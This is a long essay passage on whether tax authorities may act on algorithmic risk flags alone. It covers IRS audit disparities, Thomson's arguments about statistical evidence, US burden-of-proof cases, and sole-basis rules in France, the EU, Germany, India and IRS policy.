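Elzayn and colleagues cite estimates that each audit by letter takes the taxpayer about 30 hours and costs her $643, including the value of her time. Audits that get no reply cost the IRS the least, and Black taxpayers are more likely not to reply. Beer and colleagues found that audits by letter sometimes reduce later compliance.

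The IRS also has legal duties to police credits. By official estimates, around a quarter of EITC payments are improper, and federal rules require agencies to measure such payments, which effectively sets a minimum number of random audits of EITC returns. The IRS still has considerable freedom over how many ordinary audits it conducts, because the rules do not directly fix that number and Congress does not require the agency to put credit errors ahead of other unpaid tax. The high EITC audit rate dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted heavier enforcement in return for House Republicans preserving the credit's funding.

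### What the IRS changed

IRS commissioner Danny Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden, chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, in May 2023, four months after the first version of the race study appeared. Werfel said the agency was "deeply concerned" but needed more time to understand the causes. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the IRS was considering fewer EITC audits and more audits of "broader tax issues", with changes due before the next filing deadline.

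By September, the IRS (2023) had confirmed the study's general findings through its own work with the Treasury. It accepted that the number of EITC audits was a major cause of the overall gap. According to Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants*, Werfel promised to cut audits by letter "substantially" in fiscal year 2024 for the EITC and three other credits, which cover families, students and health insurance. NBC DFW reported that the IRS also planned to help people file accurate returns.

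Cutting the number of EITC audits should narrow the national gap in audit rates, since Black taxpayers claim the credit more often. It would not by itself change the ratio of audit rates between Black and other claimants, which depends on how the IRS chooses whom to audit among them. Werfel said the agency had also made initial changes to that selection process, and that tests suggested they would raise the return on audits.

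The estimates by Elzayn and colleagues stop at tax year 2018, before any of these changes and before the IRS adopted its 2024 scoring model for refundable credits. The ratio may have risen or fallen after 2018. Repeating the study will be harder because the IRS has since cut the number of EITC returns in its random audits.

The plan to move audits towards wealthier taxpayers depended on staff the IRS has since lost. In fiscal year 2025, audits shifted towards those done by letter, the opposite of what the plan called for. That shift does not show whether Black claimants still face more audits or more wrong flags. To find out, someone would have to estimate race again for recent returns.

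## Why should a flag alone not justify enforcement?

Some arguments against enforcement based on a flag alone weaken as models improve, because a more accurate model would harm fewer honest taxpayers. Other arguments would apply even to a model that was nearly always right, because they concern what an official should know about a person before taking her money.

### Evidence about one return

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines a woman who is forced off the road at night by a weaving taxi. She could not see its colour. Red Cab ran 60% of the taxis in town that night, and Green Cab ran the rest. The taxi was therefore 60% likely to be Red Cab's, and a civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. Yet most people feel uneasy about making Red Cab pay.

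A higher probability does not remove the unease. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third, who dies from a single pellet. One of them, Tice, fired 95 of the 100 pellets. He is 95% likely to be the killer, but it still seems wrong to convict him of murder on that figure alone.

Thomson suggests that statistical evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says the taxi that caused the crash looked red, its being red would explain why he thinks so. But Red Cab's share of the taxis in town would be the same whichever taxi caused the crash. Thomson accepts that witnesses may be less reliable than statistics, but argues that a verdict based on statistics alone is right only by luck. Similarly, someone whose friend holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery can be 95% sure that the friend will lose, but he does not know it, even if the friend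 does lose.

Suppose 95% of returns with the same entries as the decorator's overstate their van costs. Her return gets the same score whether or not she overstated hers. A garage record showing that her van covered 3,000 miles in a year for which she claimed 15,000 is different evidence, because the reading depends on how far she drove. If she had driven the full distance, it would have been higher.

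This test allows some uses of statistics. Thomson gives the example of a firm whose racial make-up differs sharply from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant, so the figures count as evidence about his case. Similarly, padding her costs would explain the decorator's high van expenses, so they are some evidence against her. Her trade and postcode are not evidence, because cheating did not cause them. A risk score can combine both kinds of information in one number, so an official has to find the entry that counts as evidence and then check for innocent explanations, such as a new van.

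A rare pattern can also seem more damning than it is. Thomson describes a killer with four unusual features that only one man in ten million shares. In a world of a billion men, 100 would fit the description, so without other evidence, a suspect who fits it has only a 1% chance of being the killer. If one return in 10,000 looks as odd as the decorator's, a million returns will contain 100 like it. If 30 of those contain a serious error, the chance that hers does is 30%, not 99.99%.

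### When statistics are enough

Philosophers disagree about whether statistics can justify a verdict. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that they are a sufficient basis for criminal conviction and civil liability. Ross lists several competing explanations of why people are reluctant to rely on statistics, including Thomson's.

Courts are also inconsistent about rejecting purely statistical evidence. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that they accept it in cases about harmful substances. If workers exposed to a chemical develop a disease at three times the usual rate, the exposure probably accounts for about two in three of their cases, but often no test can show which ones. If a court required more than statistics, none of the workers would be compensated.

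A ban on statistical proof could also make more decisions wrong. Suppose a model is right about 95% of the returns it flags, and examiners relying on their own judgement are right about 85%. In 1,000 cases, the model would produce 50 wrong bills and the examiners 150. It would be hard to justify the ban to the extra 100 people by saying that it respects them as individuals.

But a tax authority can use the model to pick a return and then ask for the mileage log, so it rarely has to choose between the model and an examiner's unaided judgement. The sick worker has nothing comparable to produce. Real flags are also often much less reliable than 95%, as the error rates given earlier show. And if the score set the bill, a decorator with genuine costs would pay as much as one who had invented them, so she would gain nothing by keeping honest records.

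The argument against relying on statistical evidence alone is therefore strongest where better evidence is easy to get. It supports a duty to look for that evidence before charging someone, but not the conclusion that statistics can never prove anything.

### Reasons that a taxpayer can answer

Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne argue in *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (2025) that a prediction is not proof and that officials should not treat it as a decision. They add that opaque systems keep people from understanding the reasoning behind decisions that affect them.

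Suppose the IRS told the decorator that she owed $4,000 because her return had scored 0.87. She could not show that the score was wrong, because it might be a good estimate of how often such returns contain errors. If an examiner wrote instead that the garage had recorded only 3,000 miles, she could reply that the garage had misread the odometer or that she had hired a second van. Specific reasons also make the result more accurate, because she then knows which records to send.

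Some models give a partial explanation. The IRS's anomaly model, for example, lists the three riskiest lines on a return. This helps an examiner decide what to ask. It explains why the model ranked a line highly, but doesn't show whether the taxpayer spent the money claimed.

Tax authorities have a good reason to keep secret how they select returns. If the IRS published its scoring formula, dishonest traders could keep each false claim just small enough to avoid a flag. But this does not justify secrecy about why the agency has disallowed a cost, since an examiner can discuss the odometer without revealing the score.

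US practice often falls short of this standard. In the IRS's *Proposed Assessments Using Schedule K-1 Income in the Automated Substitute for Return* (2001), the agency's lawyers advised that a notice of deficiency need not state the basis for the extra tax. Procedurally Taxing's *Proving a Negative* (2017), a post by a former IRS lawyer who works at a free legal clinic, describes a failed attempt to persuade an IRS office to write clearer notices. The office's manager saw no point in spending extra time on the notices because only 3% led to a Tax Court petition. But a taxpayer who cannot tell what the IRS thinks she did wrong is less likely to petition, so the low rate is poor evidence that the notices were clear enough.

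### One error in thousands of cases

An examiner who misunderstands a rule about vans might get 100 cases wrong in a year. If programmers build the same misunderstanding into a system that handles 50,000 cases, it could affect all of them. Robodebt's averaging formula spread an error this way on a much larger scale. Appeals may reveal the pattern slowly, because each official sees one file and can mistake the error for an isolated slip.

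One advantage of uniform errors is that an agency can correct them all at once. If it finds a fault in a formula, it can search for every case the formula affected and cancel the resulting debts, whereas it would struggle to trace the different mistakes of 500 examiners. The scale of automated decisions is therefore a reason to test models and to allow time between a flag and a debt, but it is not evidence that people judge returns better than models do. A person who checks a flag during that time will catch a shared error only if they have information the model lacked.

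### Who has to prove what

US courts generally presume that the IRS is correct when it determines that extra tax is due, so the taxpayer has to show that the determination is more likely than not wrong. In most other disputes over money, the person claiming it has to prove that it is due. An opinion carried by Tax Notes traces the presumption in tax cases to an 1881 ruling in which the Supreme Court described an assessment as prima facie evidence, which is evidence that is enough to win the case if the other side does not answer it.

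In *Portillo v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave two reasons for the presumption. The government needs to collect revenue quickly, and taxpayers need an incentive to keep records. *A Reply to Professor Schoenfeld* (2001) defends US tax procedure partly on the ground that whoever holds the information should have to produce it.

These reasons work well for deductions. The decorator knows where she drove and can keep a log, while the IRS would have to follow her van to find out. But they work badly for hidden income. If the IRS wrongly claims that she took $20,000 in cash, she has no document to show that she didn't.

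Courts do not presume that a flag is correct, but they normally presume that a notice of deficiency is, even if the IRS issued it because of a flag. They do not usually examine how the IRS reached its figure. The taxpayer would therefore have to disprove that figure even if the flag had only a one-in-three chance of being right, like those in the earlier worked example.

### The naked assessment

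US courts have limited the presumption where the IRS alleges unreported income without offering any support. The wording of this limit comes from *United States v. Janis*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. Los Angeles police had seized Max Janis's betting records under a warrant that a judge later found defective. The IRS used the records to calculate his average daily takings over five days, multiplied that by the 77 days police had watched him, and assessed about $89,000 in tax.

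The Court remarked that without the records, the IRS would have only a "naked" assessment with no foundation, and that the usual burden of proof might not apply to it. The Court then held that the IRS could use the records, so the remark did not decide the case, but lower courts built on it.

The Ninth Circuit's *Weimerskirch v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1979) concerned a man who had reported an income of $5,762. The IRS claimed that he had also sold heroin. An agent assumed weekly sales of 70 quarter-spoons at $30 each, subtracted $900 a week for the cost of the drug, and calculated a profit of $30,000 over 25 weeks. The IRS had information from two confidential informers, but at trial it called no witnesses and introduced no evidence that he had sold any heroin.

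The Ninth Circuit ruled that the IRS had to offer some substantive evidence linking the taxpayer to the sales before it could rely on the presumption. The judges noted that even an innocent person would struggle to disprove such a charge. The agent's arithmetic was precise, but it was not evidence that the sales had happened. A model's estimate of hidden income could have the same weakness.

The evidence also has to be reasonably reliable. In *Jackson v. Commissioner* (U.S. Tax Court, 1979), the IRS had relied solely on an unreliable informant to conclude that a man earned money from drug trafficking. The court did not find the man's testimony credible either, but still refused to apply the presumption.

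*Portillo* is closer to modern data matching. Ramon Portillo, a self-employed painter in El Paso, reported receiving $10,800 from a contractor named Navarro in 1984. Navarro later filed a Form 1099, which businesses use to report such payments to the IRS, stating that he had paid Portillo $35,305. Navarro could produce cheques for $13,925 but had no records of the other $21,380, which he said he had paid in cash. Portillo admitted overlooking $3,125, the difference between the cheques and the sum he had reported.

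An IRS reviewer thought the agent's work did not support the extra income and suggested checking Navarro's own tax return. The agent replied that it was up to Portillo to prove that he had not received the money. The Tax Court agreed with the IRS, but the Fifth Circuit reversed that part of the decision. It held that the notice was valid because the IRS had considered information about Portillo's own return. But the presumption did not apply, because the IRS had believed Navarro's form over Portillo's without substantiating the cash payments.

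A risk score would give the IRS even less to rely on than Navarro's form, because a score does not include anyone's claim to have paid the taxpayer. None of these cases involved a risk score, but their reasoning suggests that the presumption should not apply when the IRS alleges hidden income based on a score alone.

They offer much less help with deductions. Portillo had also claimed $30,917 for paint and other supplies, and the IRS disallowed $7,462 of it because he had no invoices for 18 weeks of the year. He said the paint shop had lost them. The Fifth Circuit upheld the disallowance and a related negligence penalty. If the decorator has lost her mileage log, she is in the same position.

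### The statute on disputed forms

Congress later addressed disputes like Portillo's in the Taxpayer Bill of Rights 2. According to Mondaq's *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 2 Allows Challenge to Statutory Notice*, the aim was to curb potential abuse of computer matching. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *26 USC 6201*, covers income that a third party has reported to the IRS on an official form. If the taxpayer raises a reasonable dispute about the income in court and has fully cooperated with the IRS, the agency must produce "reasonable and probative information" in addition to the form.

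This is close to a sole-basis rule for third-party forms, and it predates the current laws on AI. But it applies only in court, which few taxpayers reach, and only to taxpayers who have cooperated. IRS lawyers noted in 2001 that it does not help people who never filed a return. Identity theft creates another difficulty, because if a thief worked under the decorator's name, she can tell the IRS only that she knows nothing about the income. The Procedurally Taxing post argues that this statement should be enough to require the IRS to contact the employer before the case goes to court.

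A broader provision, *26 U.S.C. § 7491*, shifts the burden of proof on a factual issue to the IRS if the taxpayer produces credible evidence, has kept the required records and has cooperated with reasonable requests. Both provisions favour taxpayers who answer letters and keep documents.

### The case for automatic enforcement

Some computer matches are almost conclusive. If a bank reports paying $600 in interest to the decorator under her correct name and tax number, and her return omits it, an error on her part is by far the most likely explanation. The match also passes Thomson's test, because her having received the interest would explain why the bank reported it.

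The IRS lawyers argued that these forms can be trusted because the people who file them face penalties for false information and usually prepare them in the ordinary course of business. They also said that before treating a mismatch as hidden income, the IRS checks the name and tax number, looks for the income elsewhere on the return, and consults a list of payers who have filed faulty forms. The Procedurally Taxing post agrees that the forms are probably right in most cases. Some of the clinic's clients deny receiving income and then remember it when they see more details.

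Review also takes staff away from other work. The IRS's two main automated programmes closed 1.58 million cases in fiscal year 2025. If an employee works 1,800 hours a year, a half-hour review of each case would take about 440 employees, a small share of the agency's examination and collection staff. But such a review would often consist of rereading the same form. If staff spent four hours on each case contacting payers and checking their records, the work would take about 3,500 employees, or a fifth of that workforce, and most reviews would confirm the computer's result.

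Reviewing every case can cost more than the total amount wrongly billed. Suppose 1,000 matches each produce a bill of $500, and 98% are correct. The 20 wrong bills total $10,000, but reviewing every case at $50 each would cost $50,000. If 60 people objected and the authority reviewed only their cases, it would spend $3,000.

Reviewing only disputed cases is a sensible compromise for small, well-documented sums, but it protects only taxpayers who can recognise an error from the notice they receive. The quality of the notice therefore matters more.

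A tax authority can calculate the wrong bill from a reliable form if it uses only part of the form. The 2001 memo dealt with people who had not filed a return and whose income came from a partnership. The partnership's form lists each partner's share of income, losses and deductions, but the IRS counted only the income. If the form showed $50,000 of income and $45,000 of losses, the IRS would propose tax based on the $50,000.

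The lawyers defended this because the law limits how much of a loss a partner can use, and the IRS cannot calculate that limit without knowing the rest of her finances. The IRS warned people that the figure did not give full credit for deductions and asked them to file their own returns. This is a reasonable way to get non-filers to respond. But if they do not respond, the IRS may know that the bill is probably too high and still benefit from the presumption.

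### Taking the choice away from officials

Human discretion is also risky. An official who can choose whom to audit can demand a bribe, punish an enemy or protect a friend. Even honest staff can reach different results on the same return, as managers told TIGTA.

The Philippines has restricted officials' discretion for this reason. Its Bureau of Internal Revenue suspended audits in November 2025 after many complaints about how officials used their audit powers. On 27 January 2026 it issued Revenue Memorandum Order 1-2026, which limits regular audits to taxpayers selected through a "system-assisted" process. According to Cordova-De Lima (2026), a tax lawyer, the selection criteria include understating sales or overstating expenses by at least 30%. The head of the bureau must approve the list, and staff do not see taxpayers' names until the bureau has assigned the cases.

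The head of the bureau, Charlie Mendoza, told a Senate committee that this would end the "suki system", a perceived practice of repeatedly auditing the same taxpayers. *Suki* is a Filipino word for a regular customer. In the Cebu Daily News' *Taxpayers can refuse audit requests beyond scope of BIR authority*, he compares the anonymous assignment of audits to the raffle courts use to assign cases to judges.

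The order leaves officials some discretion. They can still recommend taxpayers for audit if they give written reasons, the case meets the criteria and the head of the bureau approves. Panis (2026), a tax manager at a Philippine member firm of PwC, warns that this could undermine the reform and suggests capping the number of recommendations. The criteria also include "intelligence information", so an official might still get a rival onto the audit list by supplying a false tip. When the order came out, full automation was still to come.

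Under the order, an audit begins with an examination of the taxpayer's records. If officers find a discrepancy, they must describe it in a notice stating that no assessment has been made yet, and the taxpayer can explain and send documents. An assessment can cover only the issues still unresolved and must state its factual and legal basis. The Philippines has therefore used automation to limit officials' power over selection for audit while still requiring them to justify the tax.

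### What remains in dispute

Many arguments for automation are about choosing which returns to audit. A model can make that choice more consistent and harder to corrupt, and it can save staff from reading a million returns. A tax authority can accept these arguments and still require evidence about the particular taxpayer before it charges her. The arguments about statistical proof, reasons and the burden of proof concern enforcement, so they don't prevent the authority from using a model to choose returns.

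A rule about enforcement does not address the objection that flags unfairly select some groups for audit, because people who are cleared have still had to go through the audit.

A held refund falls between the two stages, because the family goes without the money before the IRS has decided whether the claim is wrong. In her account of knowledge, Thomson argues that the more a person stands to lose if a claim proves false, the surer one must be before inviting her to rely on it. This suggests that a flag might justify a two-week delay while the IRS checks its own records, but that a delay of several months for a poor family needs better evidence, even if the law does not class the delay as enforcement.

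Reasonable people can also disagree about whether a third party's form is enough to prove a return wrong. Treating the form as proof is defensible when the sum is small, the source is reliable and the taxpayer can easily reverse a mistake. It is much harder to defend when the form reports a large cash payment that only the payer claims to have made. Penalties raise a separate problem, because a bank's form may prove that the decorator left out $600 of interest without showing whether she forgot the account or hid it.

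Cases are hardest when the taxpayer does not answer, perhaps because she has moved. The authority cannot wait forever, because evaders would then ignore its letters. It can try another address, look for evidence in its own files and make it easy to reopen the case later. If it still finds nothing and charges her, the wording of the law determines whether her silence counts as a second basis, besides the flag, for the debt.

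## What do the existing rules require?

The rules in force vary a great deal. Some require only that a person take part in the decision, while others require facts that the model did not supply. Several laws allow a computer to make the decision alone. Under a sole-basis rule, whether a tax authority can act on an AI flag and a taxpayer's silence depends on what the rule means by "sole".

### Three readings of "sole basis"

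Suppose a café owner declares sales of €150,000 for the year, including €90,000 in card payments. The tax authority's model compares her café with others that pay similar rent and predicts €170,000 in card payments. It flags her return because her card takings are so low, and estimates that she left €80,000 in cash sales off it. In fact, her café closes at noon, while most of the others stay open until the evening.

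Under what might be called the signature reading, the rule requires only that an official sign the bill. The authority would comply even if she approved a hundred AI estimates in a morning without opening a file.

If the rule is read as requiring review, the official must look at the case and have the power to reject the estimate. Her file contains the return, the card company's figures and the model's result, but nothing about opening hours, so even a careful official might approve the bill.

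Under an evidence reading, the authority needs facts about the café that do not come from the model. It could ask for the till records, compare the owner's coffee and milk purchases with her sales, or send someone to visit. A visit at two in the afternoon would find the door locked. Without such facts, the authority could not issue the bill, even if the official had read the file carefully.

The evidence reading still leaves some questions open. The card company's figures are facts about the café, but the model has already used them, so citing them alongside the estimate counts the same information twice. The owner's silence is also a fact, though it may only mean that the letter went to an old address. If the rule does not address these questions, officials decide them, as do judges in the few cases that reach court.

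Human review and independent evidence are also separate requirements. If a computer compared the café's bank deposits with its declared sales and found a large unexplained surplus, that would be independent evidence even though no person had looked at the case.

### The French and American origins

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed SAFARI, a French government plan to link official files on individuals through a single identity number. The public reaction led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. Its second article barred courts from basing any decision that involved judging a person's conduct on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public bodies and private firms could use such processing for these decisions, but not as the sole basis (*seul fondement*).

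Parliament had completely banned judges from basing decisions on automated profiles, so the word "sole" was a concession to administrators. The article did not specify what the other basis had to be. A French tax office that suspected the café owner because of her profile needed something more to act against her, but an official's own opinion might have been enough. The next article gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

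The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 applies when federal agencies compare computer files, mainly to check who is entitled to benefits. Before an agency cuts a payment or takes other adverse action because of a match, it must normally verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and give them time to contest it.

Under the Act, independent verification means that the agency must investigate and confirm the specific facts it relies on. Where relevant, these include the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when she had it. Robodebt's income averaging would have failed the requirement to confirm when the person had the income.

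The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act requires agencies to verify the information from a computer match before acting against someone, but Congress exempted the matching of tax information for tax administration. The IRS can therefore compare a café's return with reports from card companies without following the Act's verification procedure. Taxpayers have to rely on tax law instead, such as the notice of deficiency, court limits on "naked" assessments (those with no supporting evidence), and the rule on disputed third-party forms.

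### The European Union's general rule

The French idea entered European law through a 1995 directive and is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A tax bill clearly has legal effects, but opening an audit is a harder case. A long freeze on a poor family's refund is probably significant enough for the article to apply, though a letter asking for one receipt probably isn't.

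A signature alone does not take a decision outside Article 22. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture does not count. On this reading, the rule requires human review, so if a competent official considered the café's file and agreed with the model, the decision would probably comply even if nobody had checked the opening hours.

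Article 22 has two large gaps for taxpayers. It allows EU or national law to authorise wholly automated decisions with suitable safeguards, and the regulation's preamble gives monitoring and preventing tax evasion as an example. The article also protects only human beings, so if the café's owner trades through a company and the authority bills the company, the company cannot invoke it.

A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by pointing to a nominal human decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 by leaving the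 last step to the lender, and the woman might be unable to get an explanation from either.

Suppose one office of a tax authority scores cafés and another issues the bills, almost always adopting the first office's estimate. Under the court's reasoning, the estimate could count as the decision even though an official in the second office signs every bill. This is an inference, because the case concerned private lending. The ruling also does not require evidence beyond the score. An authority could show that it did not draw strongly on the score by proving that its officials gave real weight to other considerations, which need not be new facts about the café.

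The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds little for ordinary tax cases. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used by law enforcement. Recital 59, in the Act's explanatory preamble, states that systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not be classed as law enforcement systems. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the law. The oversight requirement would therefore not normally apply to a model that selects cafés for an ordinary tax audit. A tax office that also decides who gets essential benefits, as the Dutch one did, may still have a high-risk system, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers benefits separately.

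The Act comes closer to an evidence reading in criminal matters. Article 5 bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". If investigators used a profile to predict that the café owner would commit tax fraud, they would also need such facts. The ban applies only to predictions of crime, so it would not stop the tax office from sending her a bill.

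### France after the GDPR

France has loosened its 1978 rule. Since 2018, public bodies have been able to make individual decisions entirely by algorithm if they do not use sensitive data, such as health records or religious beliefs. They must tell the person that they used an algorithm, and a decision without that notice is void. They must also be able to explain in detail how the algorithm worked in that person's case. They cannot decide an administrative appeal by algorithm alone.

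The Constitutional Council, which rules on whether French laws are constitutional, upheld these changes in June 2018 but limited the use of machine learning. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the public body's control and validation cannot be the sole basis for an individual decision. This excludes a model that updates itself from each day's returns, but a fixed formula that calculates tax from declared income can still be the sole basis. A model that staff retrain and approve once a year probably can too, so the limit has more to do with control over the software than with evidence about the taxpayer.

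The Council went further in decision 2019-796 DC of December 2019. Parliament had authorised a three-year trial in which the tax and customs authorities could collect public posts from online platforms and use software to look for certain kinds of fraud. The software might, for example, find photographs of customers in the café at eight in the evening when the owner says it closes at noon.

The Council accepted most of the scheme, partly because of safeguards on how the authorities could use the results. It stated that they could not start criminal, tax or customs proceedings without individually assessing the person's situation, and that this assessment could not rely exclusively on the results of the automated processing. The Council struck out the use of the scheme to pursue people who had failed to file a return after a formal demand, because the authorities already knew about those failures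 and did not need to search the internet for them.

The decision protects people earlier than most sole-basis rules because it restricts opening proceedings as well as issuing a tax bill. It also requires more than a review of the software's output. If the photographs came from a private party held after closing time, an official who only looked at them again would still be relying exclusively on the results. Checking the till records or asking the owner would give the official another basis. However, the decision does not explicitly require such evidence, and an authority could argue that a reasoned assessment of the photographs is enough.

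Decisions of the Constitutional Council bind French courts and public authorities, so a taxpayer could raise this point before a judge. But this decision dealt with one scheme for collecting online data, and its conditions do not automatically apply to every model that the French tax authority uses to score returns.

### Germany's division of labour

Germany lets computers assess tax, but an official must handle any flagged case. Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, tax offices may issue and change assessments entirely by automated means, using the information they hold and what the taxpayer has declared. They may do this only if there is no reason for an official to deal with the case. If the café owner writes in a designated field on her return that she opens only in the mornings, that note is such a reason.

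Section 88(5) governs the risk management systems that decide which cases need more investigation. It sets four minimum requirements:

- an official must examine the cases that the system flags;
- the system must send enough randomly chosen cases to officials for full examination;
- officials must be able to pick cases for full examination themselves;
- the authorities must check regularly whether the system is meeting its aims.

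The law thus permits automation mainly where the computer has found nothing suspicious. This keeps a risk flag from automatically becoming a tax debt. Similarly, under the Philippine order described earlier, a system selects cases and officials justify the tax.

Section 88(5) supports interpreting the rule as a requirement for human review, since it requires an official to examine the flagged issue but does not specify what the examination must include. The law also forbids publishing details of the system if this could endanger uniform and lawful taxation, so the café owner has little chance of learning which comparison led to the flag.

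The evidence requirement comes from other parts of German tax law. A taxpayer's books normally count as correct unless there is reason to doubt them. In a 2015 case about a pub (X R 20/13), the Federal Fiscal Court considered a statistical method called a time-series comparison. An auditor divides the year into short periods, compares sales with purchases of food and drink in each, and looks for periods with an unusually high mark-up. The auditor can then apply that mark-up to the whole year and treat the difference as hidden sales.

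The court ruled that such a comparison generally cannot by itself prove the declared takings wrong if the books are in order or have only minor formal faults. If the books have more serious faults but nobody has proved that sales are missing, the tax office should first use methods that reflect the particular business. It can use the comparison to help set the amount only if those methods are unworkable.

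This ruling is close to an evidence reading for the café, and taxpayers can rely on it in court. It did not concern AI, but the argument for caution is stronger for a model that compares the café with other businesses. The method in the pub case used the pub's own purchases and sales. However, the protection depends on the café owner's books. If she kept no daily cash record, the tax office would have grounds to estimate her sales.

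### India's new duty to verify

India has one of the few rules written specifically for the use of AI when officers decide what a taxpayer owes. On 26 October 2026 the Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs (CBIC), which directs the central government's GST officers, issued circulars that include guidance on adjudication, in which an officer decides on a proposed demand after the taxpayer has had a chance to respond. Mint reports that officers must independently verify the accuracy of information from AI tools before relying on it or including it in an order. The Indian Express' *From registration to notices, CBIC spells out directives for GST reforms* describes human oversight of these tools as mandatory.

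The wording supports reading the rule as a requirement for evidence besides the AI output, because an officer cannot independently verify a claim by rereading the same output. If an AI tool reported that a café had understated its sales by €80,000, the officer would have to check that against something else, such as purchase invoices. But the clause concerns tools that officers use in adjudication, so it is less clear whether it covers a risk flag that led to the case months earlier, if the officer does not cite the flag in the order.

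The clause probably exists because officers had begun to use AI for legal research. On 24 August 2026, LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reported that the Gujarat High Court had quashed the cancellation of a business's GST registration, along with the appeal proceedings that followed, because a state tax officer had relied on AI-generated court judgments. The High Court called for strict verification and human oversight, and warned of contempt proceedings. An officer had made the decision, so it would have been acceptable under the signature reading.

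Other parts of the October guidance apply more directly to flags. A taxpayer accused under the provisions on fraud, wilful misstatement or suppression of facts can face a penalty of 15% to 100% of the tax. According to ETV Bharat's *GST Officers Must Establish Intent To Evade Tax Before Invoking Fraud Provisions* (2026), the CBIC told officers not to use these provisions merely because tax is unpaid or because scrutiny of a return revealed a discrepancy. Officers need specific evidence that the taxpayer meant to evade tax, and must set it out in the show-cause notice, the formal document in which the department asks her why it should not proceed.

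Low card takings are at most a discrepancy, so the café's flag could not support a fraud charge under this rule. It could still lead to a notice for unpaid tax without an allegation of fraud. Business Standard's *GST officers told to split multi-yr tax notices, substantiate fraud claims* reports that such a notice must still state the facts, the evidence and the exact amount for each year. If the owner replies that she closes at noon, the officer has to explain why he accepts or rejects that, not just write that he has considered it. The CBIC also wants officers to contact taxpayers, where feasible, before issuing a formal notice, which would give her an earlier chance to explain.

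The Supreme Court of India had already made part of this enforceable. In *Tata Steel Limited v. Union of India*, decided on 25 August 2026, the tax department had used an objection from government auditors to allege fraud. King, Stubb & Kasiva's *Indirect Tax* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the court required the responsible officer to examine the material independently and be satisfied that there were grounds for the allegation. The notice also had to contain the facts behind the allegation. The court set aside the notice and the resulting order, but allowed the department to start again within the legal time limit.

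Like a risk flag, an auditor's objection reaches the officer as someone else's suspicion. The same reasoning should stop an officer from copying a model's flag into a fraud notice, although the case did not involve AI. The case also shows the limits of the remedy, since the café owner could win in court and then receive a better-drafted notice for the same tax.

India's GST law requires officers to follow the CBIC's circulars, and Indian courts generally do not let the tax department argue against them. But a circular does not bind the courts on what the law means. The CBIC directs central officers, but a state department sent the Karnataka notices to street vendors, who would benefit only if their state adopted the same rule or a court required it.

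Some states' AI rules have a different purpose. Tax officials in Telangana had been using AI unofficially to draft notices and orders, according to The New Indian Express' *Lack of clarity on AI usage causes confusion*. In August 2026 their department banned them from entering any taxpayer data into outside AI platforms and allowed them to use these platforms only for general legal research and polishing language. Officers who break the rule risk disciplinary action or prosecution. An officer could ask a chatbot how courts treat cash businesses, but could not paste in the café's accounts. The rule protects the owner's privacy and prevents some AI-written decisions, but it does not require independent evidence before a department acts on a flag from its own systems.

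### Rules inside the IRS

The main US rules on AI are administrative policies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets conditions for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. The IRS applied the memorandum in section 10.24.1 of its staff manual, which took effect in February 2026. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, such as civil rights, privacy and access to government services.

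"A principal basis" covers more than "the sole basis". If an official relied mainly on the model's estimate and partly on the café's late filing, the estimate would not be the sole basis for the bill but would probably be a principal one. A sole-basis rule forbids the decision, but the IRS policy allows it if the agency manages the risk by testing the model, assessing its likely effects, monitoring it, training staff, providing human oversight and offering "consistent remedies or appeals".

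The policy is most explicit about the early stages, where it presumes that AI influencing audit choices is high-impact. Its list of presumed high-impact uses is not exhaustive, but it does not expressly mention assessing tax, imposing a tax penalty or levying a bank account. This emphasis is odd because a taxpayer has more to lose at those later stages. It also raises a question about remedies, because a taxpayer has no right to appeal against selection for an audit. She can appeal the result, but that would not give back the time the audit took.

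An IRS official can rebut the presumption that a model is high-impact by finding that its output is not a principal basis for a decision with the required effect. The official must document the reasons, an internal team reviews them, and an IRS board makes the final decision. An official might argue that a person reviews every flag, so the model is only one input. If the board agreed, the model would be exempt from the requirements for high-impact AI, including additional human oversight. Claiming that people already review the flags could therefore free the IRS from a duty to make sure they review them well.

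The Treasury's chief AI officer can also waive requirements, for example if one would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still necessary. The IRS can exempt a pilot project from some of the requirements.

The policy's definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour comes only from rules that people wrote. It would therefore exclude the income-averaging formula in Robodebt and the payment thresholds in Karnataka, though both caused harm. The definition includes even simple systems if they learned from data, so the discriminant function, whose weights come from past audits, appears to qualify.

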